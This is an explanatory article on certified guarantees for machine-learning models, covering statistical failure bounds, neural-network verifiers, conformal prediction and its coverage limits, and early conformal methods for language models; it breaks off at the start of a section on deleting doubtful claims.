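# Guarantees for machine-learning models: certified uncertainty and certified safety properties

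## What a guarantee about a model's output says

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. For example, engineers show it labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up following, so nobody can check it by reading it. Instead, evaluators mostly run the model on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. A guarantee is a different kind of evidence, a proved statement that a model's output has a given property under stated assumptions.

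*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about programs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Turing could prove the routine correct because the factorial has a mathematical definition. There is no such definition for recognising a cat, and Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness is an unrealistic goal for neural networks, the layered arithmetic functions behind most current models. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, such as that a slightly brighter photograph of a dog still gets the label "dog", or that a list of candidate diagnoses contains the right one nine times in ten.

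### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 10,000 cases and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p reaches about 0.03%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper bound at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. Medical reviewers apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for them, pairs the rule with the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. The same question applies to models, because a failure that the scoring misses is counted as a success.

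The 0.03% bound still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would get through 10,000 trials without a failure 36.8% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions in software) never broke one particular rule in 456 runs, but those runs covered only 114 different tasks. Counting tasks as the independent units gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the rate of violations, while counting every run would give a misleadingly low 0.66%. Test prompts written by paraphrasing a few templates have the same weakness.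 With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1 among prompts from the same template, Kaur estimates that the prompts carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts, so 10,000 trials would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

The guarantee also depends on where the test cases come from. In an extreme example from Kaur, every failure falls on a type of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A test with no failures then puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Real tests can also differ from real use. Kaur found that prompts in two widely used safety tests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 ordinary user queries, though tests built from attacks may well be closer to what real attackers send. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the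 rule of three to an agent's conversations, sensibly restarts the count from zero when the mix of tasks changes.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A bound of 0.03% is already a modest guarantee. Like any guarantee, it has four parts, and a reader needs all four to know what it covers: a property of the output (here, no failure, as the evaluator scores failures), the range of inputs or the distribution it applies to, a set of assumptions, and a method that establishes the result.

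*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a claim with all of these parts, for an imaginary customer-support service. The operator accepts one version of the service for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The property is the absence of serious failures, such as materially wrong billing advice. The distribution is over the disputes that a stated population of customers brings, weighted by how often they bring them. The assumptions include that the service's model, instructions, retrieved documents and filters do not change, and that the analysis correctly accounts for the judges' errors. The method is statistical inference from a sample of conversations.

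The property and the inputs together make up the specification. Albarghouthi writes specifications as a condition on the input followed by a condition on the output. For a scanned digit of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, one specification is that if every pixel in an image is within 0.1 of its brightness in the original, the network gives both images the same label. Another specification is for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500.

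A certificate is a checkable result that establishes a guarantee for a particular model or input. For the scanned digit, it could be a calculated bound showing that the score for "7" stays above every other digit's score for every brightened or darkened image in the set.

Choosing the specification takes human judgement, which a proof can't replace. The digit specification, for example, covers brightness but not rotation or contrast. Albarghouthi, among others, holds that stating the right property is harder than proving it. A proof contributes only to verification, which engineers distinguish from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, gives the usual definitions, in which verification addresses the question "did I build the system right?" and validation addresses the question "did I build the right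 system?"

Assumptions deserve the most suspicion, because the same evidence can support very different conclusions under different assumptions. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task of four steps, where evaluators try an agent ten times on each step and it fails all forty times. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in use with its chance of finishing the task staying at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but ten if the agent keeps the steps it has passed. Both figures also assume that the agent does no better at any step in use than it did from the starting points the evaluators prepared, which the test does not check.

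### Every input, most inputs, and one input

Some specifications cover every input in a region, so a single exception makes them false. The most studied is local robustness, the property that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same label. In the digit example, every image within 0.1 of this "7" must be labelled "7". Testing cannot prove such a statement, because even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be about 10^236 images to try. A proof about this "7" also does not carry over to the next one. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) targets global robustness, which concerns pairs of nearby inputs anywhere in the input space and is therefore harder to prove.

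Other guarantees concern a share of cases. They come mainly from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's single answer into a set of candidate answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. A typical guarantee puts coverage at 90% or more, so some sets are expected to miss the true answer. The user needs to know which cases the 90% averages over.

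Marginal coverage is an average over all inputs. Suppose a diagnostic model's prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of adults and 70% of children, and four in five patients at a clinic are adults. Coverage is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds, but that figure is badly misleading for the parents of a sick child. Conditional coverage, which holds separately for each input or subgroup, would help them, but it is much harder to get. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) includes a theorem that no method can achieve it for every input without degenerate prediction sets, such as a set that lists every possible diagnosis.

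A percentage in a guarantee can describe either the cases or the method. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) aims to prove statements such as that a hiring network gives disadvantaged applicants a "yes" at no less than 80% of the rate for advantaged applicants. The statement is about probabilities, but the proof of it is certain. The paper contrasts this with "probably sound" methods, whose proofs are valid only with a probability fixed in advance. In the rule of three, the 0.03% describes the cases, and the 95% describes how often evaluators who use the rule will state a bound that holds.

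### Whether new cases resemble old ones

A guarantee about a share of cases requires an assumption about how the cases already seen relate to new ones. Conformal prediction sets a threshold using calibration cases, which are labelled cases that the developer holds back from training. It assumes that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker assumption than the independence behind the rule of three.

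Exchangeability still fails easily. If a hospital calibrates a model on last year's scans and then buys a new scanner, the new scans are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to establish a guarantee and the cases met in use. The passage of time alone can cause it. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that a realistic split of its data by date violated exchangeability, and warns that some conformal methods "catastrophically fail" after slight departures from it.

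A proof that a property holds for every input in a region stays valid when the input distribution shifts, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. The shift can still bring inputs from outside the region, which the proof does not cover.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A program called a verifier proves guarantees for neural networks. Given a network and a specification, it searches for either a proof that the network meets the specification or a counterexample, which is an input in the stated region whose output violates it. In practice, the result can also be inconclusive, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

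A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A verifier that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound but useless. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it reaches a definite answer to every question. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), for instance, the verifier Marabou always reached a definite answer on networks with a single layer of ten neurons.

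Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they calculate with ranges. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the expression x − x is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each term treats the two terms as separate numbers between 0 and 1, so it gets a range of −1 to 1 for the result. That range is correct but too wide to prove that the expression never exceeds 0.5. Splitting the range of x in half and treating each half separately does prove it, and Boetius and colleagues describe how repeated splitting can make an incomplete verifier complete. Repeated splitting takes time, however, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that hard questions often cannot be settled with any reasonable amount of computation.

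### Accuracy, calibrated confidence and proof

Test accuracy records how a model did on particular cases. It supports conclusions about future cases only under assumptions like those above, yet it is the evidence people most often mistake for a guarantee. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A weighted average gives about 87% correct answers for a user who draws nine in ten questions from the first set and the rest from the second, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix. Accuracy on one form of a question is also weak evidence of accuracy on close variants. Zhao reports an experiment in which changing the prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved another model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

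Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. This is useful to know, but it is an average over past answers. A model that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right on 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help anyone tell which answers to doubt.

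Calibration on one set of cases can also fail to carry over to another. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined rules that use a model's confidence to guarantee a specified rate. One model had almost the same accuracy on the original items and on new ones (0.886 and 0.893), so accuracy alone would not have shown that its confidence ranked the new items differently. On those items, a 95% guarantee failed in 6.1% of random draws under one rule and in 10.9% under another, against a nominal allowance of 5%.

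When a guarantee rests on a proof rather than a record, the place to look for problems is the assumptions, which differ considerably between kinds of guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the source for the last row of the table below, proposes verifying an AI system's behaviour against a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

| Kind of guarantee | What it ranges over | What it assumes |
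|---|---|---|
| Failure bound from clean trials | The failure rate over cases drawn like the trials | Independent trials; scoring that catches failures |
| Prediction sets with stated coverage | An average over calibration sets and new cases | Exchangeability |
| Computer proof about a trained network | Every input in a stated region | A sound verifier; a deployed network that computes what the analysed one does |
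| Certificate from random sampling (randomized smoothing) | Every input within a calculated radius of one given input | Noise sampled as the theorem requires; a small allowed chance of a wrong certificate |
| Property fixed by design or by an output filter | Every output that the design lets through | A correct implementation that nothing bypasses |
| Proof relative to a world model | Behaviour in the situations that the world model describes | A world model accurate enough for the property at stake |

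## Coverage theorems: prediction sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction produces sets that are guaranteed by a theorem to contain the true answer at no less than a chosen rate. The theorem holds for any model, however poor, and any distribution of cases, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) places the method in a tradition that includes the confidence intervals Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which suits large neural networks because it trains the model only once.

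### From scores to prediction sets

The method starts from a score, a number that is high when a candidate answer fits an input badly according to the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use an image classifier as their example. The classifier gives each label an estimated probability, and a label's score is one minus that probability, so a label with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. These probabilities may be badly wrong, because the later steps correct for their errors. The developer then takes four steps:

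1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and hold back n other cases as the calibration set.
2. For each calibration case, compute the score of the true answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error rate the user will accept.
4. For a new input, put every candidate answer with a score at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

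With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new photograph contains every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.15. That might be one label for a clear photograph and four for a blurred one.

The same method works for numerical predictions. If a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, the score can be the size of the error. When the 90th smallest error is 6 mmHg, a prediction of 12 becomes the interval from 6 to 18. This score gives every patient an interval of the same width, however hard the case, so developers often choose a more flexible one. For example, they can train the model to estimate a low and a high value for each patient, then use the calibration set to widen or narrow that range. For classifiers, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a score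 that adds up the probabilities of the labels, from the most likely down, until it reaches the true one. They recommend it because the simpler score tends to give hard subgroups too little coverage and easy ones too much.

### The rank argument

If the new case's true answer were known, the new case could be scored along with the 99 calibration cases, giving 100 scores. The developer trained the model on other data, so the scoring rule treats all 100 cases alike. Exchangeability then makes every ordering of the scores equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new case's score has a 1 in 100 chance of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

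The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new case's score is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores. At rank 90, 89 calibration scores lie below the new score, so the threshold lies above it. At rank 91, 90 calibration scores lie below the new score, so the threshold is also below it and the set excludes the true answer. The 100 ranks are equally likely and 90 of them put the true answer in the set, so the probability of coverage is 90%.

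For other numbers of cases, the same count gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The developer must hold calibration cases back from training because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so their scores would be too low and a new case would tend to rank near the top. An older version, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by refitting the model with each candidate answer included in the data, which takes much more computation.

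The proof does not limit the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the method would return a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the target. With only two calibration cases and a 95% target, step 3 requires the third smallest score, but there are only two scores. The threshold is then infinite by convention, and the set contains every possible answer, which satisfies the coverage guarantee but is useless.

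### Coverage after a single calibration

The 90% coverage is an average over both new cases and calibration sets. A hospital normally calibrates a model once and uses it on thousands of patients, so it needs to know the coverage its own calibration set gives.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets of 99 cases is Beta(90, 10), a result Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vladimir Vovk. This is because replacing each score by the share of the population with a lower score turns the 99 calibration scores into random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of them. The distribution has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%.

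Smaller calibration sets do much worse. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon and calibrated it many times with a 90% target. With ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. This matches the theory, because the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and the chance that ten random numbers between 0 and 1 all fall below 0.85 is 0.85^10, or 19.7%. The shortfall disappeared with 200 cases. Kladny and colleagues object to the common claim that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. The claim is true of average coverage, but it could persuade a clinic that ten cases are enough.

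Developers can deal with this problem by collecting more calibration cases or using a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets, but makes the prediction sets larger. Duchi (2025) gives new proofs in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that, with high probability, split conformal methods come near their target coverage for the calibration data in hand.

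These results require independent draws, not just exchangeable ones, because the calibration scores settle around the true distribution of scores only when the draws are independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The book also proves that full conformal prediction has no such guarantee in general. With a contrived score and a 90% target, coverage is zero for close to one in ten draws of the training data, while the other draws have high enough coverage to bring the average up to the target.

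John Cherian's blog post *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* concludes that the method's real contribution is in the choice of score and the splitting of the data, rather than in its correction to coverage. Someone who had never heard of conformal prediction might take the 90th smallest of 100 held-out errors as a margin, which gives an average coverage of 89.1%. The conformal rule takes the 91st and gets 90.1%. This one-point correction is small compared with the 3-point spread in coverage between calibration sets, and it shrinks faster than the spread as the calibration set grows.

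### Why coverage for every patient is impossible

More calibration cases bring average coverage across patients close to 90%, but they do not equalize it between patients. In the earlier clinic example, with four adults for every child, coverage averaged 90% but was 95% for adults and 70% for children. A single threshold easily produces such a gap. If children are harder for the model to diagnose, their true diagnoses tend to get higher scores, so a threshold that includes most adults' true diagnoses excludes many of the children's. In a more extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the truth for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), which draws on papers that apply the method to medicine, begins its list of misreadings with the belief that conformal prediction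 gives individualized uncertainty.

With a 90% target, the strictest form of conditional coverage requires prediction sets to contain the truth for 90% of patients with exactly the same age, history and test results. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem for numerical outcomes. If a method has conditional coverage of 1 − α for almost every input under every distribution, then its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. When inputs include continuous measurements, practically every input has zero probability of occurring exactly.

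The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any distribution of patients, a particular input x, and any outcome y, however absurd. It then alters the distribution so that, with a tiny probability ε, a patient has exactly input x and outcome y. No other patient has exactly input x, so every patient with input x in the altered distribution has outcome y. A method with 90% conditional coverage must therefore include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time.

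With 1,000 training cases and an ε of one in a billion, however, the chance that any of them comes from the spike is about one in a million. The method therefore gets practically the same data with or without the spike, so it must include y almost as often when there is no spike. The gap between the two rates disappears as ε shrinks to zero. Since y could be any outcome, the set for x must contain each possible outcome at least 90% of the time. A method could do equally well by ignoring the data and listing every outcome 90% of the time and no outcomes otherwise.

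This result applies to well-behaved distributions as well as strange ones, because a method that guards against spikes everywhere must produce larger prediction sets everywhere, even where there are no spikes. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the inputs rules out the spikes, and some methods then approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. The guarantee then depends on the smoothness assumption, which is hard to check.

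One compromise is to require coverage only in large groups, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Prediction sets with 99.5% coverage across all patients would meet this requirement, because even if every miss fell in one such group, the sets would miss the truth for at most 5% of that group. These sets are very wide, though, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. The requirement is hard to meet because it applies to every group of that size, including groups with no medical meaning.

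### Guarantees for chosen groups and shifts

The impossibility theorem still allows guarantees for groups that the developer names in advance. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately, using only that group's scores to set its threshold. The rank argument then applies within each group. At the clinic, this would give children larger sets, raising their coverage from 70% to 90%, and would give adults smaller sets. Each group needs enough calibration cases. If only 20 of the 99 cases are children, their threshold is the 19th smallest of 20 scores, and their coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

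Developers can also calibrate separately for each true diagnosis, so that a 95% target holds both for patients with cancer and for patients without it. A new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, so the method compares each candidate diagnosis with its own threshold. This is especially important in screening, where cancers are rare and a method could reach 95% on average while missing most of them.

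Groups often overlap, since a patient can be young, female and diabetic. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a threshold for each listed group that contains the patient and using the largest. How well this works depends on the list's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. When the VC dimension is small compared with the amount of data, the intervals are nearly as short as the best intervals of the same form. When the groups can divide almost any set of more than twice as many points as there are training cases in this way, any method that guarantees coverage for them under all exchangeable data does no better than the crude solution.

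Isaac Gibbs and colleagues replaced groups with weightings of the population. For example, counting each child at the clinic three times is like moving to a clinic where 43% of patients are children. The developer specifies a class of weightings, and if the class is a simple one built from a finite list of features, the method gives the chosen coverage under every weighting in it. For richer classes, the guarantee is only approximate. There is no guarantee for shifts outside the class.

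Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, start from the idea that conditional coverage is a function with a different value for each kind of patient, so a method should control the size of the whole function. Their main version limits the root mean square of the miss rate, which penalises unevenness. The clinic's miss rates of 5% for adults and 30% for children average 10%, but their root mean square is about 14%, so the clinic would exceed a 10% limit. Keeping the root mean square within 10% also ensures that the miss rate exceeds 20% for at most a quarter of the population, whereas an average of 10% would allow this for up to half.

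Lee and Ren apply this to miss rates averaged over, for example, a neighbourhood of similar inputs, because the miss rate at each exact input cannot be determined from the data. For these averaged rates, they obtain an exact guarantee for any distribution and any number of cases. In their simulations and a test on abalone data, the method controlled these rates tightly. When ordinary conformal prediction already gave even coverage, the new sets were about as large as the ordinary ones. The guarantee is for most neighbourhoods, so a particular patient may still be in one of the others.

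### Losses other than a missed answer

Coverage treats every error as a complete miss, which is often too crude. If a scan shows five abnormalities, a system that finds four has done better than one that finds none. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe, replaces the miss with any bounded loss that never increases as the prediction set grows, such as the share of abnormalities the system fails to list. It guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

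The developer picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss within the limit after adding one imaginary calibration case with the worst possible loss. Suppose there are 99 real calibration cases, losses range from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.1. The imaginary case has a loss of 1, and the average over all 100 cases must be at most 0.1, so the 99 real losses may add up to at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows at most nine misses, which gives the 90th smallest score, as before.

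The proof again relies on exchangeability. If the developer could choose the setting using the new case's real loss instead of the imaginary one, the average loss over all 100 cases would be at most 0.1. Any of the 100 cases was equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss would also be at most 0.1. The real loss is never worse than the imaginary one, so the setting the developer actually chose is at least as cautious. A more cautious setting cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

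Like marginal coverage, this guarantee holds only on average. A method that misses a tenth of abnormalities overall could miss all of them in one patient in ten. A related method, Learn then Test, handles losses that do not fall steadily as the set grows. Its guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets, so Kladny and colleagues exempt it from their criticism.

Marginal coverage also counts every miss equally, even though leaving out a true diagnosis of melanoma can do far more harm than leaving out a harmless rash. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) introduces a method that keeps marginal coverage but chooses the sets to reduce the losses from decisions based on them. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, it led to fewer critical mistakes than the methods it was compared with, particularly when misses caused large losses.

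### When new cases come from a different distribution

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in several ways, some of which give a guarantee for the next case and others for a long-run average.

Weighted conformal prediction suits a shift that the developer can describe. Suppose the clinic calibrated on a population of 80% adults and 20% children, and the model moves to a hospital with 20% adults and 80% children. Each child in the calibration set then gets a weight of 4, and each adult a weight of 1/4. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight falls, with a small allowance for the new case. This restores 90% coverage for the next case, on average over calibration sets and patients at the new hospital.

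The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so a child with a given scan is as likely to have a given disease as before. It also assumes that the developer knows how the mix has changed, and errors in estimating the weights can lower the coverage. Even exact weights reduce the effective size of the calibration set. With 79 adults and 20 children, the standard formula for weighted samples gives an effective size of only about 31 equally weighted cases. Weighting cannot help if the new hospital treats a kind of patient absent from the calibration set. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues also covers the opposite situation, called label shift, where diseases become more or less common but each looks the same on a scan as before.

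When data drift gradually, developers can give recent calibration cases more weight, using a rule fixed in advance. The guarantee still applies to the next case, but coverage can fall below 90%. The possible shortfall depends on the weighted average of how much each calibration case's distribution differs from the new case's. Users cannot calculate it without knowing the distributions, so the method relies on the assumption that recent cases are the most similar to the new one.

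Adaptive methods make no assumption about the distribution, but they need to receive the true answer after each prediction. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the target is 90%. The method raises the threshold by 0.045 after every miss and lowers it by 0.005 after every hit, so nine hits balance one miss. The threshold cannot move far outside the range 0 to 1, because once it reaches 1 the sets contain everything and misses stop, and once it falls below 0 the sets are empty and every prediction misses. The number of misses in 1,000 predictions is therefore within 21 of the intended 100, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

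This guarantee applies to the average over the whole record, not to each individual case. After a hospital replaces its scanner, the prediction sets may miss the correct diagnosis several times in a row before the threshold adjusts, and overly wide sets later may bring the average back to 90%. A method could also reach 90% by listing every possible diagnosis in nine cases and none in the tenth. Adjusting the threshold requires prompt feedback, which medicine often lacks because a diagnosis may take months to confirm. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies a similar approach directly to an agent's decisions, such as a robot's movements, and gives guarantees for the average loss those decisions actually produce over time.

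### A frequency and a single case

Even without any shift, a 90% rate over many patients may not be what one patient wants to know. The computer scientist Ben Recht made this objection in a series of blog posts that drew several replies. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarises his argument that marginal guarantees are often not very useful and that the conditional ones people want are unavailable. He also thinks the guarantees mislead readers, who confuse the probability that the algorithm is right with the probability that a particular prediction is right.

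Defenders of the method have long conceded part of this. Shafer and Vovk title one section of their tutorial "Confidence says less than probability". They treat a 95% probability as an offer to bet at 19 to 1. That offer is fair for a 95% prediction set before anyone has seen the data, but a sensible person may want to withdraw it afterwards, because the 95% may no longer describe the prediction at hand. For example, an empty set is certain to be wrong, and if there are only two possible labels, a set containing both is certain to be right.

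The same problem affects sets that look ordinary. Suppose half of a model's sets contain both labels and are therefore always right. The other half contain a single label, and these can be wrong one time in ten while overall coverage stays at 95%. A doctor who assumes a single diagnosis is 95% reliable would underestimate the risk of error by half, in the cases where the model appears most certain. A commenter on Hullman's post raises this as a serious communication problem. Developers can check for it by measuring coverage separately for each set size, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend.

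Shafer and Vovk argue that knowing that 95% of one's predictions are right is useful, even without a 95% probability for each. They assume that each true answer arrives before the next prediction and is added to the data. Under exchangeability, and with random tie-breaking, the errors of full conformal prediction are then independent, so the long-run rate applies to a single growing data set. This partly answers the complaint about a fixed calibration set, but only for users who keep updating. For everyone else, the guarantee still applies to a group. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) interprets a 90% guarantee to mean that the prediction sets will contain the true outcome for about 90 of 100 future offenders, and acknowledges that the guarantee is not specific to any single offender.

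*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing*, a philosophical paper, argues that frequencies can't be separated from single cases. It disputes the usual view that a probability has implications for 10,000 coin tosses but not for one, because the prediction that about half of the 10,000 will be heads is itself a prediction about one event, that particular run of tosses. On this view, a patient who uses a success rate to decide about treatment is already treating it as a probability for one case, and the rate would have no practical use otherwise.

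That argument justifies using the 90% figure for a single case only until something else relevant is known, such as that the patient is a child or that the prediction set is empty. The impossibility theorem limits how far the figure can be refined using such information, because no distribution-free method can give a useful guarantee that accounts for every detail of a patient. Once the data cannot support finer groups or weightings, a more personal figure requires assumptions about the disease or the population.

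Whether an average guarantee is enough also depends on who is using it. A hospital that treats thousands of patients sees the average directly in its total of missed diagnoses. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses this point to explain the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that statistical rules predict better than clinicians. One condition for the finding is that people judge the predictions only on average. A patient may have good reason to reject that standard, even though an institution may have good reason to accept it.

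Recht also objects that acting on a prediction can change the distribution. A doctor who treats a patient alters the outcome that the model predicted, and exchangeability then fails. He further argues that "what matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong." When people can correct a bad decision later, as they often can, he considers single predictions followed by corrections nearly as good as prediction sets. Hullman accepts the limitations but disagrees with that conclusion, because a set might remind a hurried doctor of a condition that a single prediction would have left out. One commenter adds that many medical decisions leave little room for correction, because the options that remain after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than those available at the start. Hullman would test whether prediction sets lead to better decisions than what doctors would otherwise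 get, such as a fixed list of the model's top five diagnoses with no guarantee.

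## Experiments with coverage guarantees for language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a conformal method can score every label. There is no such list for the free text a language model writes. The question "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" has many correct answers, which differ in wording and detail, and an unlimited number of wrong ones. No program can score them all, and a set of every plausible answer would be too long to read. A developer can have the model generate 20 answers and select from those, but if all 20 are wrong, no threshold can put a correct answer in the set.

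Researchers have dealt with this by changing what the guarantee covers. Some methods guarantee that a set contains the right option or at least one good answer. Others guarantee that an edited answer contains no false claims, or limit the error rate among the answers a system gives when it can decline to answer.

### Multiple-choice options and next tokens

A multiple-choice test has a fixed list of answers, so split conformal prediction works as it does for image labels. Many experiments use such tests because it is easy to tell whether an answer is right.

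A language model also chooses from a list each time it writes a token (a word or part of a word), but this list is very long. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, on the first token of answers to reading-comprehension questions. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true token 91.2% of the time but had 847 tokens on average, because thousands of tokens with tiny probabilities filled them. Deleting tokens that never received a meaningful probability in a separate sample reduced the average to 142. Also sharpening the probabilities, which raises those of the most likely tokens and lowers the rest, reduced it to 4.3, with coverage of 89.7%.

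This last result needs checking. Sharpening without deleting tokens gave only 76.4% coverage. The coverage theorem holds for any score, so recalculating the threshold for the sharpened probabilities should have kept coverage near 90%. Kotla and Kotla also used the calibration set to decide how much to sharpen, which the theorem does not cover.

Even a small set of tokens gives little information about a whole answer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", and the last three only begin a longer phrase. Misses also become more likely over a sentence. If the sets for 20 tokens each had 90% coverage and the misses were independent, all 20 sets would contain the true token only about 12% of the time.

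### Sets of sampled answers

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies the guarantee to whole answers. The method samples answers one at a time, using one calibrated rule to reject poor candidates and another to decide when to stop. The answers it keeps form a set that contains at least one acceptable answer at a guaranteed rate.

Several later methods assume that sampling always produces a correct answer eventually. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and calculates which coverage targets cannot be met. Suppose a developer samples 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration questions, and for 300 questions all 20 are wrong. Even a set containing every sample would omit the correct answer about 15% of the time. The developer can therefore promise 80% coverage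 but not 90%, no matter how the method chooses among the samples.

Li and colleagues tested this on six question-answering datasets, including medical and financial ones, with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 4,000 questions from each dataset and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the permitted error rate was below the calculated minimum, and otherwise stayed close to the target or above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but each additional sample helped less than the one before.

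The calculation is useful as a warning to the developer before anyone relies on the system, but it does not show which answer in the set is correct. Merging answers that differ only in wording makes the sets smaller, though the user still has to choose between contradictory answers.

### Deleting doubtful claims

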